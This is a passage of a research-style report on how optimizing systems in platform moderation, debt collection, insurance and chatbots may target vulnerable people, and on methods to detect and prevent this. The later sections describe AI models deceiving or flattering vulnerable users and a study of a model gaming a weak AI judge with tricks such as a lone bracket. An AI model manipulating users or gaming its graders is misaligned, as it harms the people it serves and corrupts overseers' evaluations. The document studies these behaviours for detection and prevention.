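The best action is the one with the lowest score, which combines abuse with two side effects on users. Abuse is the number of scraping requests, weighted by how much personal data they return. The side effects are the days of activity that the account loses and the days on which its user files a bug report. Each side effect has its own weight, which Meta adjusts to keep that side effect within a set limit. The system adds some randomness to its predictions so that it sometimes tries actions that don't look best, and it retrains every day on the results.

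Suppose one lost day of activity counts as much as 1,000 scraping requests. For a certain account, a CAPTCHA would prevent 3,000 requests and reduce activity by half a day, for a score of −2,500. Disabling the account would prevent 6,000 requests but reduce activity by five days, for a score of −1,000. The system shows the CAPTCHA because its score is lower.

Meta tested the system on about 546,000 suspicious Instagram accounts and compared them with a similar number handled by fixed rules. Scraping fell by 59%, while activity rose slightly. Bug reports rose by 12%, which could be due to chance. On Facebook, where the existing rules were better, scraping fell by 4.5%.

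#### Innocent users who look like bots

Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the system can be too harsh on "power users", innocent people who use the platform so heavily that they look automated. They write that wrongly penalizing these users "doesn't meaningfully impact the global cost metrics" because there are so few of them.

The Facebook test shows how easily this could happen. It covered about 495,000 accounts under the new system, which were active for an average of about 3.3 days over two weeks. If Meta had locked out 500 people who would otherwise have logged in every day, they would together have lost 7,000 active days, or about 0.43% of the total. The test found a 0.43% drop in active days, too small to distinguish from chance. There is no evidence that lockouts of daily users caused the drop, but such lockouts could have gone unnoticed in the overall figure.

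These power users are at risk because the system has no good cue to separate them from bots, whereas the chatbot trained on approval could harm its rare gullible users because a cue set them apart. Suppose one in every 100 accounts with the same features belongs to a power user, who would lose 14 days if it were disabled. The average loss per account is 0.14 days, or 140 points in the example above, while disabling the other 99 accounts prevents thousands of scraping requests each. If the system could identify the power user's account, it would weigh a loss of 14,000 points against little or no abuse prevented, and would leave the account alone.

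This is neglect, since Meta gains nothing from driving away an innocent user. Adding a separate measure of harm to a neglected group can help. When Meta saw signs that the system was too harsh on people who used Instagram through a mobile browser, it added their activity as a separate measure. Activity in that group rose by 68% and scraping fell by 12%. These figures come from comparing two weeks without a control group, so other changes may have contributed. Wilson and colleagues also suggest new measures of harm or new actions for power users.

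Meta's reward also counts it as a loss when an innocent user gives up, at least if that person would otherwise have been active. When a bug left some Instagram users stuck in an identity check that asked for photos of their faces, the system stopped using the check within two days of the bug's discovery because the losses had risen. Robodebt had no such correction, and when a recipient gave up and paid, the payment counted toward the savings.

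Complaints had much less influence than lost activity. Fewer than three users in a thousand filed a bug report during the tests, and the system was bad at predicting who would. On Instagram, its predictions were less accurate than assuming that nobody would complain. Meta did limit the tests to accounts that at least one classifier had flagged at a threshold where it was right 90% of the time, but tens of thousands of the 546,000 accounts could still have been innocent. Wilson and colleagues give no figures on appeals, which would help show how many innocent users Meta penalized.

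## Debt collection and denied insurance claims

Robodebt assigned debts to people who didn't answer its letters, and private companies can also profit when people don't respond. A creditor usually wins a lawsuit if the borrower doesn't answer it, and an insurer that refuses to pay for care keeps the money unless the patient appeals.

### How a debt suit becomes a default judgment

A lender, or a company that has bought its old debts, files a complaint in an American court and has a summons delivered to the borrower. She must then file a written response or come to court on a set day, depending on the court. If she does neither, the creditor can get a default judgment, which courts issue without considering the facts of the complaint. Nobody has to show that she owes the money, as with tax audits that close for lack of a reply. With the judgment, the creditor can have the court take part of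 her wages, seize her property or empty her bank account.

Most debt suits end in a default judgment. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Growth in Debt Lawsuits Presents Challenges for Courts, Consumers* (2020) puts the share at more than 70% over the previous decade, in places that had data. Pew's *To Reform Debt Collection Litigation, Courts Need Better Data* (2022) puts it at up to 82%. The 2022 report also states that often fewer than 4% of the people sued have a lawyer, while nearly all creditors do. People with lawyers are more likely to win or settle.

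Missing a hearing is poor evidence that someone owes the money. In Temple Law School's *Six Practical Ways Courts Can Reduce Default Judgments in Debt Collection Cases* (2023), common reasons that people gave a Philadelphia court in 2022 for missing their hearings were traffic, parking, late buses and confusion about the procedure. Some people don't know about the case at the time. According to The Indiana Lawyer's *As more creditors go to court, defaults increase*, many say they found out only when they got notice that a creditor was taking part of their wages.

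*One-Sided Litigation* (Johnson Raba, 2023) found that California defendants without lawyers rarely file a response, and that creditors get a judgment in 57% of cases in the state's most populous counties. The Debt Collection Lab, a research group, looked only at California cases in which the defendant had received formal notice. Of these, 70% ended in default. The rate was 66% for Asian defendants, 67% for white, 72% for Hispanic and 74% for Black.

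### Why thin evidence can pay

Suppose a debt buyer has a list of names and amounts but no contracts or account records. Each suit costs it $150, and each judgment brings in $600 on average. If someone answers, the company drops the case because it can't prove the debt. When a share *a* of people answer, its profit per suit is

(1 − a) × $600 − $150.

The company could instead spend $200 per person on full records. Suppose it would then win every case, but would pay another $100 for a hearing whenever someone answers.

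| Share of people who answer | Profit per suit with only a list | Profit per suit with full records |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $390 | $240 |
| 30% | $270 | $220 |
| 40% | $210 | $210 |
| 80% | −$30 | $170 |

If 30% of people answer the lawsuits, suing 1,000 people from the list alone, without gathering evidence, earns the company $270,000. That is $50,000 more than it would earn by checking its claims. If 100 of those people owe nothing and are no more likely to answer than the rest, 70 of them won't answer and will lose. Gathering evidence is more profitable only when more than 40% of people answer.

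The company could earn more by predicting which defendants won't respond. As in the tax audit example, software trained on past results could learn to do this without any information about who actually owes money. At the table's prices, a suit against a Black defendant in California would be worth about $42 more than one against a white defendant because of the difference in default rates. The court figures show that this incentive exists, but they don't show that any creditor acts on it.

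The difference in who gets sued is much larger. In four California counties, the Debt Collection Lab found that Hispanic people faced debt suits at more than twice the rate of their white neighbors. The gap could reflect how much people borrow, which lenders they use or how creditors choose whom to sue, so it isn't by itself evidence of targeting.

Courts can also change the calculation by making creditors show that they are suing the right person, as Pew recommends. This would make it harder to sue from a list alone. The Debt Collection Lab reports that one law reduced default judgments for at least a few years and delayed judgments by 10 weeks. The Lab compared suits by third-party collectors with suits by the original lenders.

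### New York's tax collection system

In December 2009, New York State's tax department began using reinforcement learning to decide how to pursue people and businesses with unpaid taxes. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2011) outlines the method, and *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012) describes how the department used it.

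The system represented each debtor by about 200 facts, such as the balance owed, past payments and previous bankruptcies. It could recommend no action, a letter, a phone call, a field visit, a transfer to another team, a warrant (a legal claim on the debtor's assets) or a levy (an order for a bank or other third party to hand over the debtor's money). The reward was the money collected.

The system estimated an action's value as the money it brought in immediately plus the value of the best permitted actions that could follow. Including later actions matters because New York must issue a warrant before it can use a levy. Suppose a phone call would bring in $150 on average, while a warrant would bring in nothing itself but lead to a $1,000 levy in 40% of cases. A system that counted only immediate revenue would choose the call, but one that also counted later revenue would choose the warrant,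 which has an expected value of $400.

The system chose actions for all debtors together so that the work fit the available staff hours. It also had to obey about 300 legal and business rules, including one that barred the department from mailing a debtor who had an active promise to pay within 30 days.

Collections rose by $83 million, or about 8%, from 2009 to 2010, compared with a usual annual increase of 2% to 4%. The department issued 9% fewer warrants and 3% fewer levies, but collected 22% more per warrant and 11% more per levy. Abe and colleagues counted 35,000 fewer taxpayers facing these actions.

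There was no comparison group, so other changes may explain part of the increase. Miller and colleagues argue that conditions in 2010 should have held collections down. The economy was weak, the call center was understaffed, and a new program for matching debtors to bank accounts had already produced a windfall in 2009. The department had projected an increase of only 3%, almost all of it from the new system.

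The old procedure moved every unresolved case in the call center toward a warrant and then a levy. The new one could skip steps that were unlikely to bring in money. In one group of debtors who had no warrants but had at least one financial source the state might be able to levy, it recommended 5,103 warrants and no action in 152 cases. Government Technology's *New York State Pursues Delinquent Taxes* gives the example of a failed business that owes $100,000, which may be less worth pursuing than one that owes $10,000.

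These results count against the idea that rewarding a system for money collected must make it harsher, but they provide little evidence about whom it targets. The system could pass over debtors with no money, but a retiree with savings who doesn't understand the department's letters could still be an ideal target. Miller and colleagues don't report how often debtors disputed the actions against them or whether those who couldn't dispute them paid more.

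### Harsh tactics against microloan borrowers

Private lenders have rougher methods, such as telling a borrower's friends and family about a late payment. *When Less Is More?* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) studied microloan collectors who usually worked through a strict sequence of such "harsh" actions. It used deep reinforcement learning, which relies on neural networks, to find a better policy from the lending platform's detailed records.

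The version trained to consider one installment at a time reduced harsh actions by 49%, and the version trained to consider the whole loan reduced them by 60%. The whole-loan version also generally recovered more money than the other version or common collection strategies.

A fixed sequence of collection actions puts unnecessary pressure on people who would have paid after a reminder. Some actions may backfire, since a borrower whose lender has embarrassed her in front of her friends has less reason to cooperate. *Personalizing Debt Collections* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the research, found that an optimized policy used 63% fewer collection actions and raised the recovery rate by 8%. A field experiment helped validate the economic gain. The old sequence therefore included many actions that the platform didn't need, though the higher recovery could also have come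 from better timing.

The whole-loan policy used very few actions early in a loan and became harsher in the late stages. For borrowers with good socioeconomic backgrounds, the optimized policies worked better than the original intense strategy, with the one-installment version suited to early missed payments and the whole-loan version to late ones. The original strategy was more effective for other borrowers.

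A lender that followed this advice would be gentler with better-off borrowers and keep pressing the rest. One would expect this pattern if harshness works best on people with less power to resist it. But it may also arise because poorer borrowers need more pressure before they pay, or because their relatives step in when the lender contacts them. Yang and colleagues compared borrowers by socioeconomic background, which is only a rough proxy for the ability to refuse or contest a demand.

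### AI callers that collected less

AI could also make collection harsher by replacing human callers with machines that can call without rest. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well an AI caller collected debts for a large Chinese consumer lender. The caller had a recognizably synthetic voice and sorted borrowers' answers into seven categories. It typically asked for payment within two hours and warned of late fees, damaged credit and more calls.

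The lender set aside a random 10% of larger debts each month, and the researchers studied borrowers who were late for the second time. Half of these borrowers got calls from humans throughout. The other half got calls from the AI on days 2 to 5 after the due date and from humans after that. Because borrowers were assigned at random, differences in repayment between the groups should come from who called first.

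| Days after the due date | How much less the AI-first group had repaid, in percentage points of the overdue amount |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 30 | 0.8 |
| 360 | 0.7 |

Human callers quickly made up most of the difference, but a gap of about 1% of the amount repaid remained after a year. Borrowers who had first heard from the AI were also one to two percentage points more likely to miss each of the next 12 monthly payments.

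The human callers phoned more often, but that explained only part of the gap. On the first call that a borrower answered, the AI was 21 percentage points less likely to get a promise to pay. Borrowers also broke promises to the AI more often. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obligation to a machine and less shame about breaking a promise to it. *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) reports similar results from an experiment with 3,514 people in eleven European countries. Participants saw human collectors as fairer and were more inclined to reciprocate with them, but also felt more stigma when dealing with them.

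Before April 2022, human callers were also much more likely than the AI to use a harsher tactic, phoning a borrower's "emergency contacts", usually parents or colleagues, in the first few days. The lender then barred both kinds of caller from doing this before day 5, and the AI's shortfall through day 4 shrank from 13.3 points to 9.4. Choi and colleagues conclude that these calls are a powerful way to collect debts. But an upgrade in late 2021 had also raised the AI's early collections by about three points, so the ban may explain less of the narrowing than it seems to. If the calls do work, rewarding a system for repayment could reinforce their use on some borrowers.

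The lender also permanently assigned the AI nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of remaining principal. The researchers compared debts just above and below that limit and estimated that AI callers were nine points behind after a month and five after a year. The long-run gap was largest for borrowers with low credit scores, who were the most likely to default and whom the AI was worst at persuading.

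The AI's calls could still be unpleasant for people with small unpaid debts. It went on calling them almost twice a day for a year, long after human callers had begun calling less often about larger debts. AI calls are so cheap that a lender can keep pressing people whose debts are too small to justify a human caller's time.

The AI followed scripts, and its upgrades mainly improved its speech recognition and comprehension, so the experiment doesn't show what an AI trained to maximize repayments would learn. The human callers it replaced were closer to outcome-optimizing systems because part of their pay depended on how much they collected. Outside the automatic calling periods, they could choose which of their assigned borrowers to phone. According to the lender's research, the most productive callers relied mainly on how recently a borrower had opened the lender's app, which indicates who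 is reachable. The lender also found that skill in choosing cases mattered little.

### Denied care and the nH Predict lawsuit

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* by Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry.

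Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the US government's health program mainly for older people. His estate and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), they allege that the company and its subsidiary naviHealth used an AI program called nH Predict to deny coverage in violation of their insurance agreements.

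nH Predict compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing facility. Potter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

#### The insurer's reply

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides anyone's coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that the tool helps patients and staff plan for discharge, for example by arranging home care in time. According to the company, about 2,000 care coordinators can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, who decide each one individually under Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict.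 A spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, gave a similar account in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* and said that the lawsuit "has no merit".

Even if this account is accurate, the tool could still affect who loses coverage. UnitedHealth says coordinators use it to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care, though they make the final choice of date. A short forecast could therefore lead to an earlier review and an earlier chance of denial. If managers enforced a target tied to the forecast, coordinators would also have a reason to refer patients who stayed longer. The plaintiffs have asked for records on employees' pay and discipline, which could help show whether managers enforced such a target.

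No public evidence shows that anyone trained nH Predict to produce denials or to find patients who wouldn't appeal. It predicts stays from past cases, and people chose the reported target. But if the six million past patients include people who left early because they didn't contest a denial, their short stays would shorten the stays it predicts for similar patients later.

#### How often patients appeal

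The complaint alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The first figure has circulated as a "90% error rate", which is misleading because it covers only appealed denials.

Potter cites broader data for 2023 from KFF, a health policy research organization. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million decisions that year on prior authorization, meaning approval for care in advance, and denied 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Nobody challenged the other 2.8 million or so. These figures cover many kinds of care and many insurers, so they can't be used to confirm or refute the complaint's numbers on nH Predict.

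They also leave the true error rate almost completely unknown. If 12% of denials go to appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, insurers reverse 9.6% of all denials and uphold 2.4% on appeal. The remaining 88% could be mostly right or mostly wrong. As with Robodebt, the people who appeal may have stronger cases, and some appeals succeed because a doctor supplies information missing from the original request.

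Suppose each denial saves an insurer $10,000 unless an appeal reverses it. At the KFF rates, the insurer keeps an average of $9,040 per denial, before the cost of handling appeals. At the rates in the complaint, it keeps $9,982. If every patient appealed and 80% won, it would keep $2,000. Low appeal rates thus let the insurer keep savings from wrongful denials as well as correct ones.

#### Where the case stands

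In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two surviving contract claims depend on whether the company kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The case may therefore end without a ruling on how many denials were medically wrong.

In March 2026, a magistrate judge wholly or partly granted the plaintiffs' requests for UnitedHealth documents in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The plaintiffs argue that customers overpaid for their plans because the company didn't provide the claims review it had promised, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026). UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate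 doctrine, which generally prevents customers from challenging in court a price they paid under rates filed with a regulator. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) let the company add that defense on September 1.

The plaintiffs still have to persuade the court to let them represent other patients as a class. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) had set deadlines of December 31, 2026 for that request and December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. The September order required both sides to propose new deadlines, so these dates may have moved. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. Cigna faces one over a different system, which allegedly let its doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second.

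Debt suits and insurance denials support the part of the claim about incentives, since both are more profitable when people don't contest them. The evidence that learning systems drift toward such people is much weaker. New York's system and the microloan policies reduced harsh treatment overall, and the scripted AI callers collected less money from struggling borrowers than human callers did. The main exception is that harsh collection remained more effective against microloan borrowers without good socioeconomic backgrounds, so a lender optimizing for repayment would have a reason to keep using it on them.

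## How to detect targeting of vulnerable people

In most real-world cases so far, the evidence doesn't show whether a system targeted vulnerable people, because nobody compared how it treated them with how it treated similar people who were better able to resist. Someone who can run the system, or has records of what it did to each person, can often make that comparison.

### Why random samples miss it

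Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable and the chatbot mistreats half of them. If everyone uses it equally often, 1% of conversations are bad, and a reviewer who reads 1,000 random conversations will find about 10, which could easily pass for ordinary mistakes. About 20 of the conversations involve vulnerable users, but a reviewer who doesn't know which 20 can't see that half of them went badly.

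With rarer harm, the reviewer may see nothing at all. If a share r of conversations is bad, the chance that n random conversations include no bad ones is (1 − r)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.1%, this chance falls to 5% only when n reaches about 3,000. The reviewer therefore has to read about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing even one bad one. (A handy approximation is 3 divided by the rate.)

*Who's in Charge?* covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and 0.076% had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. A reviewer would need to read about 3,900 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a conversation of the second kind. The researchers used a small language model to discard irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model to rate the rest.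 In a validation test, the small model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations.

Reviewers can find bad conversations more efficiently by sampling where vulnerable people are likely to be. About 8% of the conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations, the figure was below 1%. In the example above, a reviewer who could pick out 100 conversations with vulnerable users would find about 50 bad ones.

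The potential for distortion also rose with the user's vulnerability, but this correlation isn't evidence of targeting. People in a crisis may raise topics on which a chatbot would give anyone worse answers, and users often sought out the distorted beliefs. To find out whether vulnerability itself changes the answers, testers have to keep the topic the same.

### Testing with matched pairs

Consider a bank that trains a chatbot to get customers to accept loans. It could test for targeting in five steps:

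1. Name the vulnerabilities. The bank lists reasons why customers might struggle to resist a bad deal, such as grief, poor English or an urgent bill. Debt advisers could suggest others that its engineers would miss.
2. Write matched pairs. One customer writes, "My husband handled our money, but he died in March." The other writes, "My husband handled our money, but I took over in March." Everything else in the two messages is the same, including income and debts.
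3. Run both messages through the chatbot before and after training, using many different loan questions.
4. Compare the changes. Suppose harmful replies rise from 5% to 15% for grieving customers and from 5% to 6% for the others. The targeting effect, calculated as for the sales assistants, is 10 − 1 = 9 percentage points.
5. Repeat the test with cues that nobody planned for.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point effect at the usual 5% significance level, the bank needs about 270 replies in each of the four groups. That is about 1,080 replies in total, roughly as many as in the random sample that contained only 20 vulnerable users. This calculation assumes that the replies are independent. Ten replies to the same question give the bank less information than one reply to each of ten questions, so it should write more questions before it adds repeats.

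Some vulnerabilities are hard to test with matched pairs because they change what good advice is. A customer who has just lost her job may need a different loan from one who hasn't, so a chatbot that treats them differently may be advising both well. Testers can also run each pair without a sales goal, as Jiang and colleagues did, to see how the model adapts its advice when it has nothing to sell.

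The bank's before-and-after comparison can still mislead if the bank changed several things during training. For example, new safety data might have made the chatbot more careful with grieving customers in particular, and the subtraction would not remove that effect. To isolate the effect of the loan reward, the bank could give a second copy the same training without that reward.

#### Cues that nobody planned for

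The fifth step matters because a model can target people using a cue unrelated to vulnerability, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did with users who liked red. A test that mentions only grief and debt would miss this. The public benchmarks those researchers tried had a similar gap.

The bank could vary details that shouldn't matter, such as a customer's name, hobbies, spelling or the time of day. It could also collect the chatbot's worst real conversations, look for what those customers had in common, and write new pairs around each suspected cue. It needs new pairs because a long search will turn up coincidences. If the bank tests 100 harmless cues at the 5% level, about five will look significant by chance. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each cue has to pass at 0.05%, but this requires more replies per cue.

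Testers should also vary where the cue to a person's vulnerability appears. A chatbot might behave well when a customer mentions her husband's death in her first message, but not when the information appears in stored notes or in the third exchange. Even thorough testing can miss targeting that occurs with cues or conversations nobody tried.

### Telling exploitation from help

A test that counted every difference within a pair as harm would penalize good service. An assistant isn't exploiting a customer when it uses shorter sentences because she struggles with English, or when it offers her more time or puts her through to a person because she is grieving.

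Jiang and colleagues' definition helps because it depends on how the assistant uses what the customer has disclosed. Explaining costs to a customer who is short of money doesn't count as exploitation, and neither does citing her money trouble as a reason to reject the company's option. Exploitation is still hard to identify, even for human labelers.

Testers can also check what the adaptation leaves out and when the omission appears. Suppose the bank's chatbot explains a loan in plain words, which may help the customer, but drops the sentence about the penalty for late payment, which helps the bank. If the omission appears only after training on accepted loans, and mainly with customers who say they find loans confusing, it is probably exploitation. If the untrained model also leaves out the penalty, the omission is more likely a clumsy attempt to simplify.

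#### The same advice can be safe for one person and unsafe for another

Treating everyone identically can also cause harm. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions, such as how to choose between paying off debt and investing, were based on Reddit posts with all personal details removed. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A judge model rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with one.

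The judge rated the answers about 5 ("safe") when it had no information about the user, but rated the same answers about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the user was described as highly vulnerable. For users with medium vulnerability, the score fell by about a point on health questions and hardly changed on financial ones. For users with low vulnerability, it stayed about the same or rose.

Users can close only part of this gap by describing their circumstances. In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five personal facts to each question, which let the models adjust their advice. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge that was not given the user's profile. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that ordinary users said they would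 mention, and the two lists largely overlapped.

The size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers didn't check the scores against experts' ratings, and their instructions let the judge score a point lower than usual for highly vulnerable users and a point higher for users with strong resources. Those instructions could account for as much as half of the two-point drop. The first experiment isn't evidence of targeting, since the models had no information about the users and the judge rated identical answers.

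The study still gives testers a good reason to show the judge each person's circumstances. An informed judge may be stricter about any reply to a vulnerable person, but if it is equally strict before and after training, the subtraction in the matched-pair test removes that extra strictness.

### Measuring concentration in a deployed system

Investigators often can't run a deployed system on invented people, but they may be able to get records of what it did to real ones. A concentration ratio summarizes how unevenly the harm fell. It is the share of harmful actions that fell on the least resistant tenth of people, divided by that group's share of people:

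concentration ratio = share of harmful actions / share of people

Suppose a collection agency contacts 10,000 borrowers and makes 400 illegal threats. The 1,000 borrowers least able to resist are 10% of the total but receive 140 of the threats, or 35%. Dividing their share of the threats by their share of the borrowers gives a ratio of 3.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that they received threats in proportion to their numbers, and the maximum of 10 would mean that they received all of them.

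Call records would let the investigators separate whom the agency pursued from how it treated them. If the least resistant tenth of borrowers received 20% of all calls, the agency called them at twice the average rate (20/10). Their share of the threats would also be 1.75 times their share of the calls (35/20), and multiplying 2 by 1.75 gives 3.5 again. In that case, the agency both called these borrowers too often and made more threats per call.

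The investigators need a measure of resistance from before the agency acted, such as whether a borrower had legal help or had answered earlier letters. If they labeled people as least resistant because they hadn't complained about the threats, the ratio would be partly circular. They should also report the number of harmful actions alongside the ratio. If the agency began threatening everyone, the least resistant tenth might receive 200 of 1,000 threats, and the ratio would fall to 2 even though these borrowers were worse off than before.

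A high ratio can have causes other than targeting. Borrowers with little ability to resist may also owe more or have older debts, and the agency may threaten everyone with large or old debts. The case for targeting is stronger if the ratio was close to 1 until the agency began rewarding its software for money collected, and if it also rises when only borrowers with similar debts are compared.

### Why complaints mislead

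Complaints are often the easiest evidence to collect, but people who can't resist a system may also be less likely to report it. Some don't know that anything went wrong. Similarly, *Who's in Charge?* points out that a chatbot user who follows bad advice and regrets it may never return to the conversation to say so.

Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, compared the number of complaints with the number of victims in nine US consumer protection cases. For each case he had the complaints against the company and the company's customer records, which showed who the victims were. Few victims had complained. One case had more than 12 million victims and only 4,271 complaints, and even the case with the highest rate had only 144 complaints per 1,000 victims.

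Raval matched victims and complaints to zip codes. After accounting for income, education and other differences, he estimated that the ratio of complaints to victims was 61% lower in an all-Black zip code than in one with no Black residents, and 43% lower in an all-Hispanic zip code than in one with no Hispanic residents. These are differences between areas, so they don't show which individuals complained.

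The gaps were also large in cases where people had typically lost more than $2,000, which they would surely have noticed and had reason to pursue. This makes it less likely that the gaps arose because victims didn't notice the fraud or didn't know where to report it. Raval thinks lower trust in society is a likelier explanation, though his evidence is limited. Distrust of government in particular doesn't seem to be the reason, because complaints to the Better Business Bureaus, private organizations, showed similar gaps.

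#### Correcting a complaint rate

If investigators know what share of victims complain, they can estimate how common the harm is:

victims per 1,000 people = complaints per 1,000 people / share of victims who complain

Suppose two neighborhoods each produce 4 complaints per 1,000 residents, but past cases show that 10% of victims complain in the first and 4% in the second. The first then has about 40 victims per 1,000 residents (4/0.10), and the second has about 100 (4/0.04).

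Raval applied a correction of this kind to fraud complaints across the United States in 2015. All-Black areas had complaint rates 30% to 40% higher than areas with no Black residents, but after the correction their estimated victimization rate was about 3.5 times as high. All-Hispanic areas had about half as many complaints per person as areas with no Hispanic residents, but their estimated victimization rate was about 10% higher after the correction. These estimates assume that the nine cases are typical of other frauds.

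Such assumptions can greatly change the result. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*, the Federal Trade Commission estimates that older adults' true losses that year were between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, or about 4 to 34 times what they reported.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that doesn't require exact reporting rates. The test divides a group's share of reports by its share of people, which has the same form as the concentration ratio. Suppose a group's ratio is 1.75, and investigators are confident that it files at most 1.25 times as many reports per harmful incident as the population as a whole. Then the group's rate of harm is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The test can run continuously as reports arrive, and in real data on mortgages and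 vaccine side effects, it identified groups already known to suffer more harm.

But the test flags only groups that are overrepresented among the reports. A group that suffers twice the average harm but reports it at half the average rate would have a ratio of 1 and look normal. Investigators therefore need to estimate how much harm goes unreported among people with low resistance.

#### Estimating reports that nobody made

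Where several people can see the same problem, duplicate reports can provide that estimate. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) applies this method to 223,416 requests that New Yorkers made about street trees. The first report shows that a problem exists, and the number of further reports before the city responds shows how readily people report it. Suppose the city knows of 50 broken branches, takes an average of four days to respond to each, and receives 40 further reports in that time. The rate is 40 reports in 200 branch-days, or 0.2 per branch per day. If people report at a steady rate, a new broken branch waits an average of about five days for its first report.

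The researchers estimated that a typical hazardous tree waited 2.2 days for its first report in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. People in some neighborhoods reported similar problems three times as quickly as people in others. Reporting was faster where incomes were higher and more residents were white or had college degrees. A city that answers requests in the order they arrive would therefore serve these places sooner without intending to.

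This method works poorly for private harm because it needs several independent witnesses, and a chatbot conversation or a denied insurance claim usually has only one. For those cases, investigators need something closer to Raval's lists of victims. They could build such a list by contacting a random sample of current and former users and checking what happened to each, much as tax agencies use random audits.

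Making complaints easier to file helps, but it may not close the gap in reporting between demographic groups. *Amplifying Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2024) reports that complaints rose by 28% when the Federal Trade Commission simplified its fraud-reporting website. The increase was fairly similar across groups, so those that had been underrepresented probably remained so.

### Predicting exploitation before training

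All of these methods look for harm that a system has already learned. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict, before training a model, what it would learn to exploit. They trained a small language model to solve math problems and used another AI model to judge its answers. Some such judges accept a lone curly bracket as a correct answer, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them.

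A model can learn to use a weakness only if it sometimes produces the right trick and the judge rewards it. The researchers therefore calculated each trick's exposure, the number of rewarded uses to expect in one training step:

exposure = replies per step × how often the model produces the trick × how often the judge accepts it

Each step had 256 replies. Suppose the model writes a lone bracket in 0.5% of replies and the judge accepts it 80% of the time. The exposure, or expected number of accepted replies per step, is 256 × 0.005 × 0.8, or about 1. If the model falsely announces that its answer is correct in 4% of replies and the judge accepts this 30% of the time, the exposure is about 3. The false announcement should prevail, even though the judge is much easier to fool with a bracket.

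The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs. The first trick it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it was the trick the judge accepted most often in only 6. The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. When correct answers are rare, an accepted trick may be the only reply in its group to earn a reward, so training reinforces it much more strongly.

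Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, the model later switched to a trick that the judge accepted more often. The predictions also come from one small model, 14 known tricks and math problems. The researchers had to add the tricks to the model's earlier training data, because the original model almost never produced them and did not learn to exploit the judge.

The study didn't involve vulnerable users, but a developer could adapt the calculation by measuring exposure separately for each member of a matched pair. Suppose the bank's untrained chatbot falsely tells 2% of customers that a loan offer expires today. Grieving customers who hear this accept the loan 60% of the time, and other customers 10%. In 1,000 conversations with each group, the chatbot would be rewarded for the lie 12 times with grieving customers and twice with the others.

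The comparison with ordinary replies also matters because Lyu and colleagues found that a trick tends to spread only if it earns rewards more often than the model's average reply. If honest replies persuade 30% of customers in both groups, training should discourage the lie with most customers and encourage it with grieving ones. The bank could check this with a small trial before training. The trial would need simulated customers or volunteers, since testing the lie on real grieving customers would exploit them.

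## How to change training so that exploitation does not pay

A company that detects a targeting effect still has to remove its cause. In the worked example, the effect arises because gameable users, 2% of the total, rate harmful flattery 0.9 and honest advice only 0.4. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, safety data and filtering left the same kind of rating gap in place, which helps explain why neither reliably stopped the harm.

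Sometimes a developer can replace the goal, as in the simulated tax audits that targeted all underpaid tax instead of overclaimed credits. Companies that train on approval or sales will usually want to keep those goals, so most remedies adjust the reward or limit the information the system has about each person.

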